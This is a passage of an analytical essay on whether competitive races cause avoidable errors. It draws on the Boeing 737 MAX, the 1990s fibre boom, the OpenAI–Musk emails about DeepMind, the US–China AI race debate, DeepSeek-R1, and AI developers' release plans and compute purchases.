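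The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down by itself. The software relied on one sensor, though the aircraft had two. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds if the software activated by mistake. In 2020, a US House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, years before the aircraft carried passengers, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing also had a reason to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

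Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft for about 20 months, which cost Boeing many billions of dollars. Boeing's error was avoidable by the definition used earlier, because the company served its own aims badly and already had the evidence. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the case as a precedent for AI, arguing that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. The House committee also blamed that pressure. But using both sensors would hardly have delayed the aircraft, so Boeing could have raced Airbus without taking this risk. Competition explains Boeing's hurry better than it explains why nobody acted on the simulator result.

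In the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, companies raced to lay fibre-optic cable because they overestimated how fast demand was growing. They had heard that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, but it had grown about that fast only for a short time in 1995 and 1996. By 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, had published evidence that traffic was doubling only once a year. Over three years, doubling every hundred days multiplies traffic by nearly 2,000, while doubling every year multiplies it by eight. Most of the new cable lay unused when the boom ended, and Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the biggest builders, went bankrupt in 2002.

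The amount of unused cable overstates the companies' mistake. Most of the expense is in digging the trench, so it made sense to lay plenty of spare fibre. A company could also have known that the industry was overbuilding and still hoped that its own network would survive. But the growth figure was wrong, and anyone could have checked it from 1998 on. WorldCom also falsified its accounts, and some competitors cut costs to match profits it had never made. A company that overestimates demand, as some people think the builders of AI data centres are doing, can ruin itself even if it judges every rival correctly.

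### Hindsight and the choice of cases

One of two objections Belfield's readers raised is that his argument benefits from hindsight. In 1939, they argued, nobody could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been so terrible that it was right to race against even a small chance of it.

Some invented numbers show when this works. Suppose an enemy monopoly would mean a loss of 1,000 units, and that if the enemy is sprinting, sprinting too cuts the chance of that monopoly from 50% to 10%. Sprinting then avoids an expected loss of 400 units if the enemy is sprinting and nothing if it isn't. If sprinting itself means a loss of 10 units, it makes sense as long as the enemy is more than 2.5% likely to be sprinting. If it means a loss of 100, the threshold is 25%.

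The downside of racing includes any new danger it creates. If hurrying to build AGI adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster that also does 1,000 units of harm, that danger alone adds 100 units of expected harm. An argument for racing that was good enough for the physicists of 1939 may therefore fail for AI developers who are equally unsure about their rivals. It could also fail for the physicists if we count the danger from later nuclear weapons.

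Belfield concedes most of this objection. He calls the scientists "arguably right, ex ante", given what they knew then, and says the American decisions of 1957 to 1959 were defensible too. He and Christian Ruhl go slightly further in a shorter version of the argument, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), which says the physicists were "surely right" to sprint in 1942. His remaining claims are that better information would have been valuable and that both projects continued after it arrived.

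The same numbers support him on the first point. If the enemy is 40% likely to be sprinting and sprinting carries a penalty of 100, sprinting blindly is worth 60 on average. Finding out first whether the enemy is sprinting, and sprinting only if necessary, is worth 120. If the penalty is 10, finding out adds only 6. So checking whether the race is real matters most when racing is itself dangerous. This makes the large assumption that the answer arrives in time. The Americans needed four years to find out whether the missile gap was real.

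The other objection is that Belfield chose cases that fit his argument. He discusses two mistaken sprints at length and gives the counterexamples a few lines. If a hundred countries had raced and only ten had been mistaken, someone collecting mistakes would still have ten examples. Belfield agrees that his essay can't show how common such mistakes are. He wanted readers to remember that they had happened, and to ask whether they were making one themselves.

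He does think there are reasons to expect overestimates, such as fear and the money that armed forces get from a frightening enemy. But there are also pressures the other way. Groves underestimated the Soviets, whom he thought too backward to build an atomic bomb soon. The cases in this section help show the different ways a race can go wrong, but they don't show how often races do, because they are famous races, not a random sample. Even with more cases, successful deterrence would still bias the record, because the attack never comes and the race can look unnecessary afterwards.

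Belfield also sees a warning in the atmosphere at RAND during the missile gap. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks there in his first summer, and turned down a generous pension because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect it. He and his colleagues believed they understood the danger better than the public or even the president, because they had read the secret estimates. "My clearances had been my undoing," he wrote later. Belfield thinks people in AI safety will recognise the mood. But the mood is weak evidence that a threat isn't real, because people facing a real threat would feel the same way. The secrecy is the more useful warning, because it kept outsiders from checking the claim their work depended on.

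A rival's progress may be harder to check in AI than it was in missiles. Satellites settled the question of the missile gap because launch sites are large and take about two years to build. Belfield and Ruhl warn that software is harder to verify, and cite the engineer Missy Cummings's argument that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and so tempt others into an expensive effort to match it. Some inputs are visible, and Belfield suggests tracking large computing centres, government spending, and researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Tracking these would probably reveal a national sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but it would be much less useful for telling which of two companies with similar data centres had the better unreleased model.

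## What AI developers believed about their rivals

Companies rarely publish what they think of their rivals, but OpenAI and Elon Musk, who co-founded it in 2015 and left in 2018, made years of old emails public after Musk sued the company. Before OpenAI existed, its founders were already worried about losing a race.

### The fear of DeepMind

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, the year before. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation.

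OpenAI's founders were right that Google was ahead. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed in testimony that Google was by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. The founders also feared what Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, would do with that lead. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in 2026 that Musk had been "fixated" on Hassabis and had once asked at a dinner whether Hassabis was evil, according to AIChief's *Google's AI architect lived rent free in Elon Musk's head*, a copy of a report by The Verge.

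The phrase "AGI dictatorship" comes from a September 2017 email to Musk from Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Brockman and Sutskever agreed with Musk that Hassabis might create such a dictatorship, but their main objection was to Musk, who wanted to run a new for-profit OpenAI. They argued that it made no sense to fear a dictatorship under Hassabis and then build a company that could make someone else a dictator.

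The emails contain little evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule anything. Musk testified that he was inspired to found OpenAI by a conversation in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, shrugged off the idea of AI wiping out humanity. If his account is accurate, it was a reason to worry about Page rather than Hassabis. Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026) reproduces a January 2016 email in which Hassabis warned Musk that giving AI away as open source might make the world more dangerous. Someone who wanted sole control might have said the same, but Sutskever largely accepted the point. Musk replied "Yup" when Sutskever told him that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

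It is hard to say whether the fear was justified, because DeepMind never gained the kind of lead that would have tested it. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. A company that wanted sole control would hardly have done that knowingly, though Google may not have recognised how important the design was. The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?* reports that Google reorganised its AI division in 2026 and moved Hassabis from head of DeepMind to chairman. This suggests that Google had more power over the technology than he did, which would not have reassured anyone who feared Google.

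OpenAI also had evidence that its rival was divided. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, a separate laboratory within Google, had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, compared with OpenAI's 600. DeepMind had rented 5,000 of Brain's GPUs for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, and had apparently lost computing time whenever Brain was busy. Musk nevertheless wrote about "DeepMind/Google" as one opponent, which fits Jervis's finding that leaders see an adversary as more unified than it is.

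### Three estimates that can be checked

In February 2016 Musk thought DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind", apparently meaning something like human-level AI, might not pass 50% within two to three years but would probably pass 10%. DeepMind had built no such system by February 2019.

DeepMind's failure alone doesn't show that Musk was badly wrong. An event with a 30% chance fails to happen 70% of the time, compared with 99% for an event with a 1% chance, so the failure favours the 1% estimate by a factor of only about 1.4. Sutskever's reply, ten hours after Musk's email, is better evidence. He wrote that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and that it was still doing "pretty badly with language". Musk therefore had a good reason to lower his estimate that same morning. He must have found it hard to know whom to believe, though, since by July 2017 Sutskever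 himself thought AGI might be only six to eight years away.

Musk said it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This is sensible when overreacting does little harm. When Altman heard in December 2015 that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. If the rumour was exaggerated, OpenAI wasted some money. The rule is much worse if a developer responds by skipping safety tests.

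By 2018 Musk was sure that OpenAI would lose unless it changed. In January he said it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and in December he put its chance of being relevant without a dramatic change in execution and resources at 0%, "Not 1%". He said it needed billions of dollars a year. After the trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyer spoke of his "very bad predictions", according to iTnews' *OpenAI defeats Elon Musk's lawsuit*. OpenAI is now one of the three leaders, but it also found the money Musk said it needed. It set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and a Microsoft executive testified that his company had spent more than $100 billion on the partnership. Altman seems to have agreed with Musk about the money, since he wrote in October 2020 that OpenAI couldn't "hold a candle to DeepMind" without many billions.

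Musk also had a reason to sound pessimistic in early 2018, because he wanted OpenAI to join his car company, Tesla. In a February email that OpenAI has published, he called Tesla the only path with any hope of matching Google. He had left OpenAI by the time he gave his 0% estimate in December, so that estimate was less obviously a bargaining position.

The third estimate came from Sutskever, who wrote in July 2017 that there was reason to believe AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He expected deep-learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, a 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold improvement. Chips improved quickly, but far more slowly than he expected. According to Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, American technology companies have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI infrastructure for 2025 to 2027. People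 still disagree about whether anyone has built AGI.

The $10 billion estimate now looks far too low, though "ultimately" leaves open the possibility that cheaper hardware will make it true. The error was fairly reasonable in 2017, when researchers had few measurements of how performance grows with computing power. It may have made the race look closer than it was. Google could easily afford $10 billion, so anyone who believed the figure had to conclude that Google lacked only the right ideas.

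### What the litigants chose to release

OpenAI published its collection in December 2024 to show its side of the story, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. OpenAI blacked out some passages. The trial in April and May 2026 added hundreds of pieces of evidence, including texts and diary entries, as Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The lawyers chose this evidence to win a case about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, according to Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), so the verdict did not settle whose account of the early years was true.

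Both sides in the case between Musk and OpenAI had something to gain by emphasising the threat from Google, because it makes OpenAI's turn to profit look necessary and Musk's early donations look public-spirited. The fear was probably sincere, because it appears in so many private messages from before the dispute. But we can't tell how often the founders expressed doubts about it in messages that neither side wanted to use. We also have much less evidence of what Google's leaders were planning, because Google was not a party to the case.

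### A countermove or another racer

If AI is coming anyway, as Altman argued in May 2015, a laboratory may achieve nothing by abstaining, but it doesn't follow that an extra laboratory makes the world safer. To do that, the new laboratory would have to be more careful than its rivals and finish first, or prevent anyone from dominating. Brockman gave the second reason in 2016, suggesting that many AI agents of similar ability could keep one bad actor in check.

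This is a decent answer to the danger of dictatorship, but it does not address accidents. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding firms makes a disaster more likely. OpenAI's founders understood the problem. In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race that stayed close until the end.

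OpenAI went on to create more competitors. Researchers alarmed by its pace left to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* describes the result as an "arms race for market share" among companies that had presented themselves as safer alternatives. OpenAI also seems to have sped up Google, the rival it was founded to restrain. Google had mostly limited its chatbot LaMDA to testers, but after ChatGPT became a success in late 2022, it released a competitor within months.

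Sutskever and Brockman realized that their response to a rival could create the danger they feared. In September 2017 Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of the new company, though he expected his influence to fall to 25% as the board grew. They rejected these terms, but admitted that they had been willing to ignore who would control AGI because they were thinking about their financial return.

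Fear of a rival can also lead people to consider hindering it. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, who acted as a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, told Musk there was little chance of a good future "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Musk doubted that he could meaningfully slow Demis Hassabis down. PC Gamer's report of the exchange mentions no attempt to do so.

The founding of OpenAI added a competitor to the race. It may also have reduced the risk that one company would control AGI, since three companies now lead the field and none has shut out the others. That benefit depends on whether Google would otherwise have had no serious competitors. After Google published the transformer, someone else might well have used it to compete, perhaps a few years later. So founding OpenAI probably reduced the risk of dictatorship less than its founders hoped, and it made the race faster than they intended.

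### The case for a race with China

In July 2017 Musk sent his colleagues a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely. He thought OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and later a government project.

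The idea that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian rivals in AI became much more influential after ChatGPT's release. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations. The same year, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that democracies scale up AI quickly while denying their rivals the best chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits for becoming democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior military equipped with AI.

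American officials from both parties have said similar things. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". Vice President Vance worried that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" between AI and human goals. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Lawfare article by two law professors (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), quotes these statements.

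The case for accepting more danger to beat China to AGI depends on two beliefs being true: that China is trying to reach AGI and could get there first, and that whoever gets there first gains a large and lasting advantage. If the lasting advantage is small, there is little reason to accept more danger. America also has time to be careful if China isn't pursuing AGI, even if the advantage would be enormous.

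### The case that it is misread

Arbel and Tokson mostly dispute how much winning the AI race is worth. They argue that the race to the moon ended when somebody landed there, but military and commercial AI will keep improving in both America and China. A lead is also hard to keep because knowledge leaks through spies, papers, open models and staff who change jobs. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Arbel and Tokson think that faster progress in America also speeds up progress in China.

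A few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines for decades, because these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI depends on the chips these machines make, so an American lead in computing power may last longer than a lead in models.

Self-improving AI is a bigger problem for Arbel and Tokson's argument, because it might let a small lead grow. They answer that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and that AI would run into shortages of hardware and electricity, which China is good at supplying. They may be right, but nobody has yet seen how far self-improvement goes. They add that even a large lead becomes permanent only if its owner uses it to disable or subjugate the other side. A temporary lead would matter a great deal to a government that was willing to use it that way, or that feared its rival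 would.

Graylin, who has spent 35 years in technology businesses in China and the United States, makes a similar case for the Asia Society. He notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and that the most popular AI model among users of one programming tool changed nearly every month in 2025. He says that Washington sees a prisoner's dilemma when much of the situation is a stag hunt. But in his version, America hunts the stag (superintelligence) alone while China settles for the hares (ordinary commercial uses of AI). In the standard stag hunt, a player who hunts the stag alone catches nothing. The comparison therefore assumes that America could not reach superintelligence alone, while people who favour racing believe it could.

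Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, written for the Stimson Center, accept that there is a race but argue that putting AI to use matters more than building the best model. China already deploys more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. If they are right, America is mistaken about what to compete for rather than about its rival. But they also give people who doubt the race some reason for concern, because they say China could build the world's largest data centres faster and more cheaply than America if it decided to. China generated more than 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than the United States, the European Union and India together.

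### A claim with many uses

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the use of the Chinese threat in lobbying. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restricting American innovation in fields such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 opponents of a Californian bill to require safety tests for powerful models told voters that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules. Soon after his essay, Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund that invests mostly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

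People also use the claim to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China can't catch up. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company's view of how to beat China suits its business. Either view could still be true, but we learn little about China from a company's support for it. We would learn more if companies often cited China in favour of rules that cost them money, but in nearly all of Transformer's examples the policy suited the company.

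Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. It also reports that one official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. However, Musk and Brockman expressed a fear of China in private emails that July. They were reacting to a published Chinese plan to lead in AI generally, not to a secret crash programme to build AGI. Altman's claim, for which nobody has produced evidence, could have grown out of a sincere worry.

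The article discloses a possible source of bias. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the think tanks that shaped the American chip controls. The article criticises the think tanks' work on those controls, so the shared funding doesn't seem to have biased it in their favour.

### How close China is and what it wants

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so both estimates are indirect evidence of China's lag.

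| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch, May 2026 | Open models with the best closed models | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open models with the best closed models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Graylin, 2026 | Chinese with American frontier models | 2 to 3 months |
| Amodei, 2026 | Chinese with leading American models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

Graylin gives no source for his figure, and he is arguing that chip controls have failed. Amodei is arguing for more controls, although one might expect someone trying to raise fear of China to claim a smaller gap. The two independent estimates fall between theirs. Those estimates can't include unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

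A gap of a few months means China isn't far behind, but it doesn't show that China could take the lead. A developer can use distillation to catch up with a better model, but it can't copy a model that nobody has built. During an American pause, Chinese companies would catch up and then slow down if they depend heavily on copying, but would move ahead if they rely mostly on their own ideas. Graylin doubts that copying explains much of China's progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. That shows they can invent things, but not how much they also copy.

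Klaassen and McDonald say chips are still China's main constraint. Graylin thinks Chinese alternatives are one or two generations behind the best Western ones. China has also been reluctant to buy some of the American chips available to it. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing made Chinese companies ask for approval to buy it, and according to Graylin, none had been sold when he wrote. A government sprinting towards AGI would presumably want every good chip it could get, whereas one preparing for a longer contest might accept a delay to build up its own chip industry.

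Chinese policy documents give little evidence of a sprint towards AGI or superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, the country's main plan for AI, mentions neither. It aims to spread AI through industry to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reports no government move to pool the country's computing power, which a large state project would probably require. The government could have secret plans, but it probably couldn't hide the enormous data centres that a sprint would need.

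Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, say they want AGI, though they have much less money. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by the same account. We can't tell how much of this restraint is voluntary, because the Chinese companies might race harder if they had more chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for laboratories with few advanced chips.

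These documents also don't refute Aschenbrenner, who predicted that Beijing would wake up to AGI, not that it already had. That prediction is hard to disprove, since its believers can always say it hasn't happened yet. For now, the evidence supports a narrower claim than American officials usually make: Chinese companies are close behind American ones, but there is no public sign that the Chinese state is racing to reach AGI first. Confusing the companies' progress with a state race to AGI is an avoidable error, since the Chinese plans are public.

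### DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released its first model of this kind, o1, four months earlier. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. According to Graylin, neither the American nor the Chinese government knew much beforehand about what DeepSeek had achieved.

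Much of the shock came from a report that DeepSeek had trained its model for less than $6 million. The figure was real, but many people misunderstood it. In its technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1, DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of GPU time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. It said this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. In September 2025 its researchers reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history.

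People had been comparing the price of one DeepSeek training run with the entire budgets of American companies. In January 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, offered a fairer comparison when he wrote that one of Anthropic's models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On that basis, DeepSeek's model was several times cheaper, not a hundred times, and part of the saving was expected because training gets cheaper every year. People could have avoided the mistake, because DeepSeek had explained in December, a month before the panic, that its figure covered only that training run.

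Nearly everyone took R1 as support for what they already believed, a tendency Jervis had described. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said it showed Trump had been right to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung" American companies. But OpenAI had released o1 while the order was in force, so the order can't have held the company back very much. Amodei thought R1 made chip controls even more important, while opponents of the controls thought it proved they didn't work.

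Arbel and Tokson see R1 as their best example of leaking knowledge. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but releasing o1 showed competitors that the approach worked. This is plausible, though DeepSeek had described the training method it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so it may already have been developing a similar model. Knowledge also flowed in the other direction, since Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

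DeepSeek's R1 was good evidence that a Chinese company could follow a new American advance within months, but it did little to show that China had a national project, because a hedge fund owned DeepSeek. American officials still treated it as a move by China, and Chinese officials began to take more interest in the company. In February 2025 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was among the business leaders who met Xi Jinping. That summer, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that the opening line of America's AI Action Plan had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. The belief that China was racing to build AGI was wrong in 2025, but it could become true if American policy makes Beijing more interested in AGI.

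## How developers' plans, forecasts and investments turned out

Developers' plans are easier to check than their beliefs about rivals, because plans often include a date or a number. Missing a target isn't enough to show a mistake, since a company that always meets its targets may be setting them too low. We also need to know the consequences of the miss and what the company could have known when it decided.

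The cases that outsiders can check overrepresent failures, because a late flagship model makes news for weeks, while few people ask whether other models met their planned release dates. Most of the figures come from the companies or from anonymous employees. The record is therefore more useful for understanding how plans go wrong than for estimating how often they do.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

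Google announced its chatbot LaMDA in May 2021, 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it mostly to testers. A wider release risked embarrassing Google, because chatbots make things up and people expect Google's answers to be right. Other companies had already been embarrassed. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after users got it to post racist messages. Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days in November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out.

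Google underestimated how many people would want an unreliable chatbot. OpenAI made the same mistake, releasing ChatGPT as a modest "research preview" and then struggling to keep up with demand, so Google's error looks reasonable. Google had heard the opposite argument from two of its own engineers, who urged it to release a chatbot and left in 2021 when it wouldn't, but every large company has employees who think it is too slow.

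Google announced Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT, in February 2023 with an advertisement in which the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google could have caught the error with a quick search, and haste is the most likely explanation for why it didn't.

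Google's late start did far less lasting damage than the company feared that winter. In October 2026 Alphabet said that Gemini, Bard's successor, had a billion users, according to the Israeli news site ynet. Google could offer its chatbot to people who already used its search engine and phones. An equally late start-up without those users might not have recovered.

### Meta's expensive recovery

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Users found it disappointing and learned that Meta had entered a different version, tuned for conversation, in a popular ranking of chatbots. Meta also postponed the largest model in the family. That June it paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI laboratory. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026.

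Meta recovered after a year and a great deal of spending. By August, a later version of Muse Spark ranked above Google's best model on a widely used index, according to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covered by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether Meta could have recovered for less money.

Meta also reorganised itself around AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 it laid off about a tenth of its staff and moved around 7,000 people into AI teams, according to IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Replaced 10% of Staff With AI*. On 2 July Mark Zuckerberg told employees that agents had progressed more slowly than he expected, PYMNTS reported in *Zuckerberg Tells Meta Employees AI Agents Are Advancing Slower Than Expected*. He also admitted that the reorganisation had not gone as cleanly as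 he intended.

His forecast may have been reasonable, and four months of slow progress hardly refutes it. Acting on it so quickly is more questionable, because a company can't easily get back people it has dismissed, whereas it can find other uses for spare computers. Meta could have tried agents in a few departments first. In 2025 the research group METR had reported that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The tools of 2026 are much better, but the result was a good reason to measure the tools' effect before reorganising. If Meta mainly wanted to save on wages because it was spending up to $145 billion on infrastructure, though, the forecast about agents was more a justification for the layoffs than a cause.

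### The Gemini model that never came out

In May 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would be available in June. Google missed that date because the model was not good enough at writing code, according to Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations*, citing Bloomberg. Google added more programming examples to the training data in late June, with disappointing results, and reportedly started training again. Alphabet's shares fell about 4% on 16 July. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, in *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱*, blamed the delay on bureaucracy, a shortage of computing power and the loss of staff. In August SemiAnalysis reported that Google might have shelved the model and turned to Gemini 4, and ranked Google eighth among AI laboratories.

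Google probably made an avoidable error when it promised a date a month ahead for a model that still had a serious weakness, but refusing to release the model was not a mistake. Google waited even though it knew that its shares would suffer and that its rivals had just released strong models. Its concern was quality, whereas OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety, but the episode still shows that a leading company can miss a release under heavy competitive pressure and remain in the race. By late October, Pichai was telling investors that Google's Gemini 4 models led the field.

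### Two targets at OpenAI

At the end of 2024, OpenAI hoped ChatGPT would reach a billion users within a year. It had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and reached a billion months later than planned. The delay seems to have done OpenAI little harm. Its annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and roughly $70 billion by autumn 2026, although the later figure comes from unnamed sources. Missing an ambitious target by a few months is hardly a strategic mistake, unless the company spent money as if it were sure to meet the target.

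OpenAI did meet another target, at least by its own measure. In October 2025 Sam Altman said the company wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 but might fail. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had one. OpenAI used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and choose the priorities.

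OpenAI set the target, decided what counted as an intern and measured the result. People had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to the trade publication Help Net Security. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim, but a critic with a stricter definition could have marked the same system as a failure. OpenAI's next goal, an automated researcher by March 2028, will be easier to judge if the company says in advance what such a system must do without help.

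### Buying computing power before the demand exists

Ordering the wrong amount of computing power is harder to correct than delaying a model by a few months. Amodei says it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre, so a developer has to guess customer demand that far ahead.

The best amount of computing power to buy usually differs from the average forecast of demand. If a developer loses 3 in profit for every unit it lacks when a customer wants it, and 1 for every unit that stands idle, another unit is worth buying as long as the chance of it standing idle is below 75%. At that point, the expected gain (0.25 × 3) equals the expected waste (0.75 × 1). The best purchase therefore covers demand 75% of the time and leaves some capacity idle just as often.

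The table shows what this means if demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 500 units.

| Units bought | Chance that some stand idle | Average loss if a missing unit costs 3 and an idle one 1 | Average loss if a missing unit costs 1 and an idle one 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 25% | 350 | 150 |
| 300 | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 75% | 150 | 350 |
| 500 | 100% | 200 | 600 |

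A developer that expects to need 300 units should buy 400 if shortages would cost it more than idle machines, and only 200 if idle machines would cost it more. If it buys 200, it will run short three times in four. An outsider who sees idle machines or a shortage therefore can't conclude that the developer made a mistake.

Amodei discussed his own version of this problem with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. His simplified example assumed that $50 billion of computing power supports $150 billion of revenue. Each dollar of capacity a developer lacks then loses it $2 of profit, and each dollar it leaves idle loses $1, so it should buy enough to meet demand two times in three. He also pointed out that a developer can use spare capacity for research. If that research is worth half of what the capacity cost, an idle dollar loses only 50 cents, and the developer should buy enough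 to meet demand four times in five.

Competition makes a shortage more expensive, because a customer who can't get service may go to a rival and stay there. If that raises the cost of a missing unit from 3 to 9, the developer should buy enough to cover demand nine times in ten, which in the example means 460 units instead of 400. The larger purchase makes sense if lost customers rarely come back. But if they switch easily, like the programmers who changed their favourite model nearly every month in 2025, the developer is overspending because it exaggerates the threat from competitors.

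### Anthropic's eightyfold quarter

This simple calculation fails for very large errors, because a company can survive paying for some idle machines but not for an unlimited number. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold every year and stood at about $10 billion annualized at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if Anthropic ordered computing power on that scale and revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would owe $1 trillion a year with only $250 billion in revenue. He said nothing could save it from bankruptcy even if revenue reached $800 billion. He chose to buy less and accept that Anthropic might have to turn customers away.

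Anthropic soon ran short of computing power. In May, Amodei told a conference that the company had "tried to plan very well for a world of 10x growth" but had seen 80x, and that this explained its difficulties with computing power, VentureBeat reported.

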